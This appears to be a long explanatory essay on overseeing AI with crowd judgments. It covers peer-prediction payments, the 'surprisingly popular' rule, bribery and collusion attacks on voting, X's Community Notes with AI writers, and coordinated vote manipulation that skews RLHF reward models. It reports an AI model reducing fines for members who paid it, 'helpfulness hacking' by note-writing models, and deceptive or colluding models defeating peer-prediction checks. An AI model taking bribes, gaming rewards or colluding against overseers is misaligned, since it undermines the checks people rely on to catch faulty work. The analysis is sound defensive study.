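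The software also needs accurate estimates of how often reviewers see faults, and the reviewers have to agree with those estimates. Dora gains by reporting a fault only if she thinks Emil has more than a 27.5% chance of reporting it, which is halfway between the two forecasts. If she finds a subtle fault that she thinks Emil has a 20% chance of noticing, she can expect to earn $8.00 on average by reporting it and $8.38 by staying silent. This version of peer prediction therefore discourages reviewers from reporting faults that only a few experts would notice.

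Later researchers made the uninformative equilibria less attractive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) classifies every equilibrium for reviewers who each see one of two signals, such as "fault" or "no fault". It shows that a slight change to the payment rule can, in general, make truth-telling pay more than any other equilibrium. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), the uninformative equilibrium still exists, but a group that repeats the same uninformative report earns nothing.

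Rewarding honesty is harder when the system doesn't know what reviewers expect. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of such systems, honesty can never pay strictly more than a set of equilibria in which everyone relabels their answers. If all reviewers swap "fault" and "no fault", their reports contain the same information as honest ones and predict one another equally well. The overseer needs outside knowledge to tell what each label means, just as they needed a trusted check to choose between two equally large groups of reviewers.

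### Asking what others will say

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need for the overseer to know reviewers' expectations in advance. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the crowd predicted:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

The predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and each person also earns a score for predicting the shares accurately. The scheme works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about others' opinions. Someone who sees a fault expects more people to report one than someone who sees none does. Each should therefore expect the rest of the crowd to underestimate how common their own answer is, even if they think they are in the minority. Prelec proves that truthful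 answers maximize a person's expected score, assuming the crowd is large, its members start from the same expectations and the others answer truthfully.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the scoring method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, and the method heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize them.

The same two questions can also help an overseer decide which answer is right. The "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the crowd predicted. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* describes the rule's best-known example, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is large and historically important, and they expect others to agree. Many who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes.

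Suppose 65% of people answer "yes" and predict that 90% will say "yes", while 35% answer "no" and predict that 75% will say "yes". The average prediction for "no" is about 15%, but its actual share is 35%, so "no" wins even though most people answered "yes". Prelec's scoring gives "no" an information score of 0.93 and "yes" a score of −0.26.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that more people give than respondents predicted, made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in surveys on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It needs an informed minority that knows what others believe. If people have no idea how others will answer and predict a 50-50 split, the rule returns the majority answer. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' tests on AI models, it did no better than a single answer.

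The rule's inventors acknowledge that people could try to subvert it. The dosing example suggests that this may be fairly easy, although MIT News describes it as very hard. Suppose a large crowd has the same abilities and expectations as Dora and Emil. To get a sound module rejected, adversaries report a fault and predict that nobody else will, which makes "fault" look surprisingly popular. They succeed once they make up 7% of the crowd, compared with 44% under majority voting. For this crowd, the rule does protect patients slightly better than a majority vote, because getting a faulty module approved takes 23% of the crowd instead of 17%.

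### When someone else pays more

All these payment schemes are designed for reviewers who act separately and want only the payment. If Dora and Emil can talk, they can agree to approve everything and earn $9.78 each. An outsider can also pay one of them to lie. In the example, honesty earns Dora about 63 cents more per module than lying, so a contractor who offers $1 for each approval outbids the hospital. To outbid a bribe of $1,000, the hospital would have to raise the maximum payment from $10 to $16,000 per module.

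A bribe can even cost the briber nothing. Buterin (2015), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes this attack in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits Andrew Miller with the idea. Some blockchain systems need facts about the outside world, so they ask users to vote and reward those who match the majority. Suppose the reward is $10. An attacker promises to pay $11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

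| Most others vote for | Voter's pay for a true vote | Pay for a false vote, no bribe | Pay for a false vote, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| The falsehood | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With the promise, a false vote pays more whatever the others do, so voters have a reason to cast one even if they expect the attack to fail. If everyone votes falsely, the falsehood wins, the system pays the voters their $10, and the attacker pays nothing.

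The attacker needs a believable way to guarantee the bribe, such as a deposit held by a program on the blockchain, and a way to confirm how people voted. Buterin discusses requiring voters to put down large deposits, which they lose if they are in a narrow minority. The bribe then has to exceed the deposit as well as the reward. Voters could also coordinate so that 51% vote for the truth and 49% collect the bribe, but each of the 51% would earn more by switching.

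*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) classifies the attack as theoretical, and Buterin thinks that enough people may vote honestly regardless of money for such systems to work in practice. In *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) study bribes to the people who maintain a blockchain. They find that honest behavior is no longer an equilibrium when a bribe depends only on following the briber's instructions. The attack fails in some of the remaining equilibria, but in another everyone takes the bribe and the attack succeeds.

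AI reviewers may be open to bribes too. In *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), AI models played a game in which a leader could fine members who didn't contribute to a common fund. GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on members who offered it payments, even when its instructions were to put the group's earnings first.

A disputed vote on the betting site Polymarket shows how hard it can be to tell whether outside interests decided the result. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to holders of a digital token called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to how many they hold. DL News explains that those who vote against the majority pay a penalty. In March 2025, token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with Donald Trump, although neither side had announced an agreement. CoinDesk (2025) reports that about $7 million was at stake and that many users suspected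 a large token holder of manipulating the vote, though this remains unproven.

Voters had a reason to go along with a wrong answer even without a bribe. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets without a central operator, cites this vote to explain why people may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders visibly back a falsehood. At the time of the survey, five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA votes. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, described in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), found that the people ruling on disputed bets had often placed bets themselves. Such voters may gain far more from a false verdict than they lose in penalties.

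Most disputed votes look less suspicious. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave AI models web access and asked them to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before the final decision. The three best models agreed with the official outcome 88% to 90% of the time. But a voting system that usually follows public evidence can still fail on the few questions where someone has enough money at stake to interfere.

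### Peer prediction for AI models

The assumption that reviewers want only the reward is somewhat more plausible when the reviewers are AI models, because an overseer controls what a model is rewarded for during training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models without an answer key.

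Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate and often much weaker model, the expert, estimates how likely participant B was to write its answer, first without seeing participant A's answer and then after reading it. A's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability:

score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

In one example, reading Eve's answer made the expert worse at predicting Grace's. The log-probability of Grace's answer fell from −309.0 to −325.4, so Eve scored −16.4. Each participant's final score combines its results across all the participants and experts.

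Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts from the same expectations, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Consistently relabeling the answers may earn the same reward, but it loses no information. They also prove that when participants have different expectations, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough varied participants and experts.

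The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, telling some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. A weak model asked to judge the answers directly did worse than random guessing at identifying honest ones when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

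Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the answer alone, so testimony changes little. Because a weak juror depends on testimony, an honest witness helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of harm, which widens the difference between the two witnesses' scores.

The trend was uneven, though. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 54% of questions when the participants were the same size as the expert, 71% when they had 0.5 billion parameters, 66% at 1.5 billion, and about 80% for Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter model got the higher score more often than the honest copy did.

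Rewarding honesty also does not always identify the right answer. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer would therefore need to test the method on questions with known answers in each field before relying on it.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, which lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 34.2%. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores, using an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters. Accuracy rose to 43.2%, recovering 54% of the loss. After milder deceptive training, the method recovered between half and three-fifths of the loss. This is a good result for such a small expert, and better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. But the scores came from groups in which three of the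 four participants were honest.

The method is less reliable when at least half the participants are deceptive. In a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. The deceptive participants had all been told to deceive but had not planned their answers together, so a coordinated group might do more damage. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only a participant that deceives alone, and that guarantees against collusion remain an open problem.

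### Predictions inferred from past answers

An overseer can also estimate what one model's answer implies about another's from their past answers, without asking either for a prediction. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use such estimates to combine answers. If the overseer knows that a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, and models err independently, the best weight for its vote is

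ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)].

The accuracies are usually unknown, so the researchers estimate them from how often the models agree. They also propose a rule called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which reverses part of the surprisingly popular rule. The original rule reduces support for an answer if the votes cast made that support predictable. The inverse rule instead subtracts the support each answer would have been expected to get if every other model had given a different answer.

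In their example, two models always answer a two-option question correctly and two guess at random. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The original rule then picks the wrong answer because the two accurate models' agreement was predictable. The inverse rule counts that agreement as evidence of reliability and picks the right answer.

With four fairly strong models, the best versions of the weighting method raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on a test of which AI response people prefer, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%, so the method still got most of these questions wrong.

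The experiments included no adversaries, and colluders could exploit the inverse rule because it favors predictable agreement. Suppose two reviewers copy one answer sheet filled in by coin toss, while two honest reviewers are each right 90% of the time. Whenever both honest reviewers disagree with the copiers, the inverse rule picks the copiers' answer, because the copiers' answers predict each other perfectly.

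### Strategic votes without malice

David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in 1996 that reviewers may vote against their own judgment even when nobody pays them and everyone wants the right verdict. A vote changes the verdict only when the other votes are evenly split, so a careful voter should consider what such a split would imply about the correct answer, and this may outweigh the voter's own judgment.

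Suppose nine reviewers with the same abilities as Dora and Emil decide by majority, and one of them sees no fault in a module. That reviewer's vote changes the result only if exactly four of the other eight vote "fault". If the others vote honestly, those four votes are strong evidence of a fault, because false alarms are rare. The module is then 85% likely to be faulty, so the reviewer should vote "fault" if missing a fault is as bad as raising a false alarm.

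The trouble here comes from the voting rule, which requires five reports out of nine to reject a module, even though four are already enough evidence. If the hospital lowers the threshold to four, each reviewer can simply report what they saw. The panel then catches 90% of faulty modules, compared with 73% when honest reviewers use majority voting, but it wrongly rejects 0.8% of sound ones instead of 0.1%.

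Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that requiring unanimity can backfire for a similar reason. They studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, but their argument also applies to a panel that must be unanimous to approve a program. Suppose sound and faulty programs are equally common, and nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time. A reviewer who suspects a fault can change the outcome only if the other eight approve. If those eight are voting honestly, the odds that the program is sound are about 377 to 1, even after counting the reviewer's own suspicion, so the reviewer should approve too.

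If every reviewer reasons this way, their approvals become weaker evidence. When reviewers consider false approvals and false rejections equally bad, they reach an equilibrium in which those who suspect a fault still approve 77% of the time. The panel then approves 20% of faulty programs and blocks 48% of sound ones, while honest majority voting would misjudge about 10% of each. If reviewers consider a false approval ten times as bad as a false rejection, the panel approves only 0.4% of faulty programs but blocks 86% of sound ones.

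An overseer can avoid much of this by asking reviewers to report what they saw or give a probability, and choosing the decision threshold separately. This works when reviewers share the overseer's goal. But annotators whose preferences will shape a model have another reason to misreport, because exaggerating may pull the model closer to what they want.

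## Volunteers judging AI-written notes on X

Since September 2025, volunteers on the social network X have judged fact-checks that AI systems write. They do this through Community Notes, a program that attaches short notes to misleading posts, usually with a link to a source. Contributors propose notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note to everyone once people who usually disagree have found it helpful. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), anyone can run an AI writer through a public interface, but only people can rate the notes. A human crowd therefore still decides which notes appear.

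Many of the volunteers care who wins an argument. Earlier research cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that contributors are more likely to rate a note unhelpful when someone from the other political side wrote it. Under a simple majority vote, whichever side had more raters on a post would therefore decide the outcome.

### How X scores a note

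A rater marks a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's software then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) defines the baseline as a single number for the whole system that reflects how readily raters approve notes in general, and leniency as the same measure for one rater. Someone who approves nearly everything gets a high leniency, so their approval adds little to any note's score.

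The software infers viewpoints, which can be positive or negative, from who tends to agree with whom. Raters don't enter their politics. The formula predicts a higher rating when the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, and a lower one when the signs differ. A note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

The software also penalizes large values for helpfulness and viewpoint, and Chuai and colleagues point out that the penalty is five times as large for helpfulness as for viewpoint. The model therefore mostly attributes an approval to viewpoint when a shared viewpoint could explain it. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

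Suppose 100 people rate each of three notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, every rater has zero leniency and a viewpoint of +1 or −1. The baseline is 0.17, the value the software finds in the real data.

| Note | Approvals from the +1 side | Approvals from the −1 side | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | No |
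| Broadly liked | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Rated by one side only | 100 of 100 | No ratings | 100% | 0.69 | 0.14 | No |

The partisan note gets an average rating of 1 from one side and 0 from the other. Without the penalties, these ratings give two equations, 0.17 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1 and 0.17 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0, so the note's helpfulness is 0.33. The broadly liked note has fewer approvals overall, but it passes because 70% of each side liked it.

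For the note that only one side rated, helpfulness and viewpoint add up to 0.83, but the ratings don't determine how to divide that total. The penalties divide it by assigning five times as much to viewpoint as to helpfulness. Even if the note is excellent, it can't pass until people on the other side have rated it too.

A rater filter removes contributors whose ratings match the system's verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This catches careless raters, but a large enough bloc can change the verdicts its ratings are compared with. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the model gives all raters equal influence on a note's quality score after adjusting for viewpoint. They propose a version that accounts for rater quality, which they hope will need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate.

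### How much AI systems write

X makes AI writers qualify before volunteers see their work. Software checks a new writer's 50 most recent notes for working links, abusive language and opinion. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated not helpful, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict don't count against the writer. Of 65 accounts that started to qualify, 32 submitted a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active when Miller and colleagues wrote.

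AI-written notes did well early on. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of public data from September 2025 to March 2026, counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts. X showed 18.0% of them publicly, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Volunteers gave about 304 ratings for every AI note shown, compared with 908 for every human note shown.

Most notes, whether written by AI or by people, never got a verdict. Among those that did, R Street Institute found that raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. It estimated that X would show nearly twice as many AI notes if volunteers rated all 7,040 of those waiting for more ratings. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones that attracted raters. Volunteers may have skipped many of them because the posts didn't need correcting.

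Raters' main complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. The reason "note not needed" appeared in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note, for example, correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings that included this complaint. Raters complained about opinion and bias less often with AI notes than with human notes.

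In June 2026, the Community Writer, an AI writer built by X's own team, proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X showed, but received only 22% of ratings. These figures imply that it produced almost four times as many shown notes per rating as all other writers combined.

Part of this efficiency comes from deleting notes early. Software checks the incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if it looks unlikely to succeed. This saves volunteers' time, but it also means fewer notes end up judged "not helpful". Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted and rejected notes together as low-quality, but they acknowledge that they did not control for the different posts and budgets of other AI writers.

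Most of the selection happens before any volunteer sees a note. According to the June figures, the Community Writer drafted notes about 240,000 times, and its filters let through about 40,000. Raters approved about 3,600 of those. The main filter is an AI model trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. If it wrongly predicts that they will find a true note unhelpful, they never see the note and can't correct the mistake.

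DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that the six accounts powered by the Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI notes in September 2026 and 55% of all notes rated helpful. The program was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company, but DiResta argues that X has "ended up reclaiming much of that power." About 9% of these accounts' notes are approved, counting deleted notes, which is no better than the rate for other leading AI writers. DiResta attributes the accounts' dominance partly to money and access, since X can draft notes in bulk with its own models, while outsiders have to pay to search X's posts or use its AI model, Grok.

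Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as everyone else, that its code is open, and that humans keep control. Raters can reject a note, but they don't choose which posts the AI examines or how it words the correction. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but some may not have had time to write a better one.

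The number of raters hasn't kept up with the number of notes. DiResta found that 88% of all notes were still waiting for enough ratings, a share that has been fairly stable for three years. A note effectively needs ten ratings to be shown, and over half of the waiting notes have fewer.

### Approval is not accuracy

X asks raters whether a note is helpful, which depends on its tone, relevance and sources as well as its truth. The formula can distinguish notes that both political sides approve of from notes that only one side does, but it can't detect a mistake that both sides believe.

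The evidence on the accuracy of human-written notes is encouraging. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other work in which notes agreed with fact-checkers far more often than they disagreed. All of these notes date from before AI writers arrived. Notes on breaking news may also be less accurate than notes on vaccines, a subject with plenty of published evidence.

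Raters don't seem to penalize slanted argument much. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) found almost no overall relationship between notes' helpfulness ratings and their use of persuasion techniques (a correlation of 0.039). Notes that exaggerated consequences were rated somewhat more helpful than others (an effect of 0.255, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum). Notes with straw-man arguments were rated slightly less helpful. This suggests that a writer could gain approval by oversimplifying, though it doesn't mean that the notes were false.

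AI systems can learn such habits from the ratings. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed training note writers by "reinforcement learning from community feedback."

1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a new note.
2. Have the AI system write notes, and use the reward model to simulate ratings from a varied crowd.
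3. Put the simulated ratings through the scoring formula to get each note's expected helpfulness.
4. Adjust the AI system so that it becomes more likely to write notes with high expected scores.

The simulated users are on different sides, so a note that pleases only the larger side earns little reward. But the reward includes no separate check of whether the note is true. If a polished false note scores 0.55 and a dull accurate one scores 0.45, training favors the false one.

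Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to get worse as models become better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also warn that AI writers could converge on one bland, inoffensive style. As a partial remedy, they suggest rewarding notes that try new approaches and giving raters two AI systems, one arguing for a note and one against it.

The accuracy of human notes may be a poor guide to the accuracy of AI notes. Suppose 10% of proposed notes are false, and raters approve 60% of true notes but only 20% of false ones. Then 3.6% of the notes shown are false. If an AI writer learns to make its false notes as appealing as its true ones, that share rises to 10%. The approval rate also rises, so the writer would appear to have improved by X's own measures.

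The Community Writer's training, selection and redrafting already push its notes somewhat toward what raters like. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok whose training, according to Miller and colleagues, "uses inputs about what people previously found helpful." For each post, the system samples up to three notes from each model and picks the one that another model scores as most likely to be found helpful. If that note hasn't won approval after an hour, the system drafts a second version, and it may try again after three hours.

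Other parts of the system do examine evidence. Both writing models can search the web and decline to write when they can't find good sources. For posts with pictures or video, a separate filter compares the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If the note says a video is old footage, for instance, the source has to contain the same video. These checks should catch some false notes that raters would miss. But Miller and colleagues measure the quality of the Community Writer's notes by raters' verdicts, so their figures don't measure accuracy.

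Accurate notes can also fail to appear. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building an AI writer to correct rumors about US elections. In an earlier case, influential accounts used screenshots of changing vote totals to claim that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed the claim. Both people and AI systems proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to be shown.

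An AI writer trained on that outcome might learn to avoid election rumors, because its training data would show well-sourced notes about them all marked as failures, and its quota would shrink if it kept writing them. DiResta also found that many local government websites block automated access, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published.

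In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Helpfulness rose most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim.

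A reviewer who knows the facts can contribute more by correcting a note than by casting a single vote, which others can outvote. But De and colleagues measured improvement with the same helpfulness score, so the accuracy of the revised notes remains uncertain. X showed collaborative notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

### Disagreement without sabotage

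Cross-party agreement on a note can disappear once the note becomes visible. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X had shown between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and were no longer shown. Notes received many new ratings after they appeared publicly. Raters who shared the note writer's viewpoint gave the note more support, while those with opposing views increasingly voted it down. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

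Some of these later raters may have been acting strategically, and others may have sincerely disliked the note, but the ratings alone can't distinguish them. Either way, the ratings show that early raters can differ from the people who arrive after a note is public, so a verdict based on the first ten or twenty ratings may not represent the wider crowd.

Nobody can directly count the good notes that real raters wrongly hold back, because there is no complete record of which notes are good. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore ran X's published scoring code on simulated ratings. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a true leniency and viewpoint. They then generated the ratings using the scoring model's formula, with some randomness.

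When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the code worked well. It held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The main simulation had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and its ratings were spread unevenly across notes, as real ratings are. On average, each rater judged less than 1% of the notes.

There, the code held back 30% to 40% of helpful notes under the mildest conditions, even though every rater was honest. When raters differed widely in leniency, it held back more than 80%. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the notes it published failed the standard for helpfulness or neutrality. Sparse ratings probably caused much of the decline from the small test, although the notes also varied more in quality.

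These error rates make the system look worse than it would seem to a reader. They count it as a full error when the code publishes a note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 or withholds one with 0.41, though the two are almost equally helpful. Under the mildest conditions, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. The missing notes are the more serious problem, and field evidence also suggests this. Truong and colleagues cite a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

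### Raters who want the wrong verdict

Truong and colleagues then added adversarial raters, who behaved normally on weak notes but voted against notes good enough to publish. When these raters made up about 12% of the crowd and always behaved this way, the system published only unhelpful notes. The adversarial raters did not need to coordinate. The threshold is somewhat lower than the 17% that can overturn a majority vote among many reviewers when honest reviewers are right 60% of the time.

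The simulated saboteurs barely changed the share of unhelpful notes that the code published. All the published notes were unhelpful only because the helpful ones were no longer being published. When a system requires broad agreement, saboteurs can block approval more easily than they can force it, as with the panel that needed seven votes of nine.

Saboteurs who attacked only notes with one viewpoint needed to make up about 20% of the crowd to suppress nearly all of their targets. The code went from publishing around 20% of the targeted notes to publishing 1%, while other notes were almost unaffected. If honest raters were polarized, or mostly rated notes from one side, a crowd with as few as 5% saboteurs could be enough.

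Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the rater filter. It removed most of the uncoordinated saboteurs while they were rare, but stopped working when they reached about 12% and began to shift the verdicts it judges raters against. This can't be the whole explanation, because switching the filter off in a further test hardly changed the results. In the coordinated attack, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

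Another possible cause is that the model has only one viewpoint scale. If the largest disagreement in the ratings is between saboteurs and everyone else, the software may treat it as a difference of viewpoint, which would make good notes look partisan.

The 12% figure is useful more as evidence of a weakness in the design than as a forecast for X. The simulation included the core scoring model, the rater filter and the basic publication rule, but left out further protections that X uses against abuse and organized groups. It also represented each rater's biases as a single number. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters when the researchers collected it, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts. On the other hand, the simulation spread its adversarial raters across notes at random, while a real group could concentrate on the few notes it cared about.

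*Gaming Consensus*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines the opposite attack, in which a group tries to get a poor note shown. Using X's historical data, it found that coordinated users could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings by faking agreement between viewpoints. In unusual cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score.

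This attack may be the more worrying one for AI oversight, because it would let someone approve faulty work with very few votes. But 10.7% is the highest figure the study reports, and it applies to the core scoring model without X's protections against abuse, targeted manipulation and organized groups. The researchers have since added defenses to X's algorithm that at least partly address this weakness.

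The news outlet Indicator identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. The five accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the posts they protected and proposed notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Notes on 84 posts disappeared at a higher rate than usual. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, but says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

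Five accounts can be enough to hide a note that has few ratings. Suppose a note has 20 ratings that average 0.62, and viewpoint and leniency play no part. Subtracting a baseline of 0.17 gives a helpfulness of 0.45, so X shows the note. Five "not helpful" votes reduce the average to 0.50 and the helpfulness to 0.33, so X stops showing it. If the note had 200 ratings with the same average, the five votes would lower its helpfulness only to 0.43, and X would still show it.

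Indicator's evidence does not prove that the five accounts were responsible for every note that disappeared. Political notes often lose support anyway, as Chuai and colleagues found, and other users may have voted against the same notes for their own reasons. Some of the group's arguments were also correct, and some of its attempts failed. The campaign took place before AI systems could write notes, but it targeted human ratings, which AI-written notes depend on just as much.

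Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes that favor one viewpoint, as a sign of coordinated suppression. X can't rely on its own model to sort the notes by viewpoint, because the same attack makes the model's estimates less accurate. Someone outside the voting system would have to judge which viewpoint each note favors.

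## Training and ranking models on crowd votes

AI developers also use people's votes to train chatbots. Most of these votes are comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. A wrong vote can affect answers that nobody has reviewed, whereas a wrong verdict on X affects only one note.

### How comparisons become scores

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other:

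score of A − score of B = ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)].

A computer then finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 75 of 100. A's score is ln(60/40) = 0.41 above B's, and B's is ln(75/25) = 1.10 above C's. These scores predict that A would beat C 82% of the time, though nobody has compared them. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, which puts A 70 points above B.

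A single score per competitor can misrepresent the votes. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51 votes to 49, while B beats C by 90 to 10. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows total wins, so B comes first with 139, ahead of A with 102. The fitted scores imply that B beats A 63% of the time, although A won their actual contest and would rank first if C were removed.

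Ranking by total wins amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators who understand such a rule may misreport their preferences to steer the result.

### From scores to a trained system

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant way of training chatbots on people's judgments. Like the training proposed for note writers on X, RLHF rewards the chatbot for outputs that score well with a reward model. In RLHF, the reward model learns from people's rankings. Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

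A reward model can use the Bradley–Terry formula, but it calculates each score from the text of the answer. It can therefore serve its purpose of scoring answers that no reviewer has seen, but any mistakes it has learned also affect those scores.

Suppose the hospital trains a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. Reviewers compare answers that differ only in whether they warn about weak kidneys, and honest reviewers prefer the warning 60% of the time. If a coordinated bloc casts a sixth of all votes, always against the warning, the split moves from 60–40 to 50–50, and the difference in score between the two answers falls from 0.41 to zero.

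Training can magnify the change. Developers commonly add a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the chatbot's original behavior. The best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(score difference ÷ β). The figures in the table are calculated for a β of 0.1 and a chatbot that originally gave the warning half the time.

| Bloc's share of votes | Votes for the warning | Score difference | Trained chatbot gives the warning |
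|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 98% of the time |
| One tenth | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| One sixth | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| One fifth | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

Here, a bloc of one tenth of the reviewers removes the warning from about one answer in seven, including answers about drugs that no reviewer considered. The same bloc would not change the outcome of a large majority vote on a single answer.

Real reward models learn many features of an answer at once, and training pushes the AI system toward whichever combination scores highest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the trained system may produce responses unlike any the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores are least reliable on such responses.

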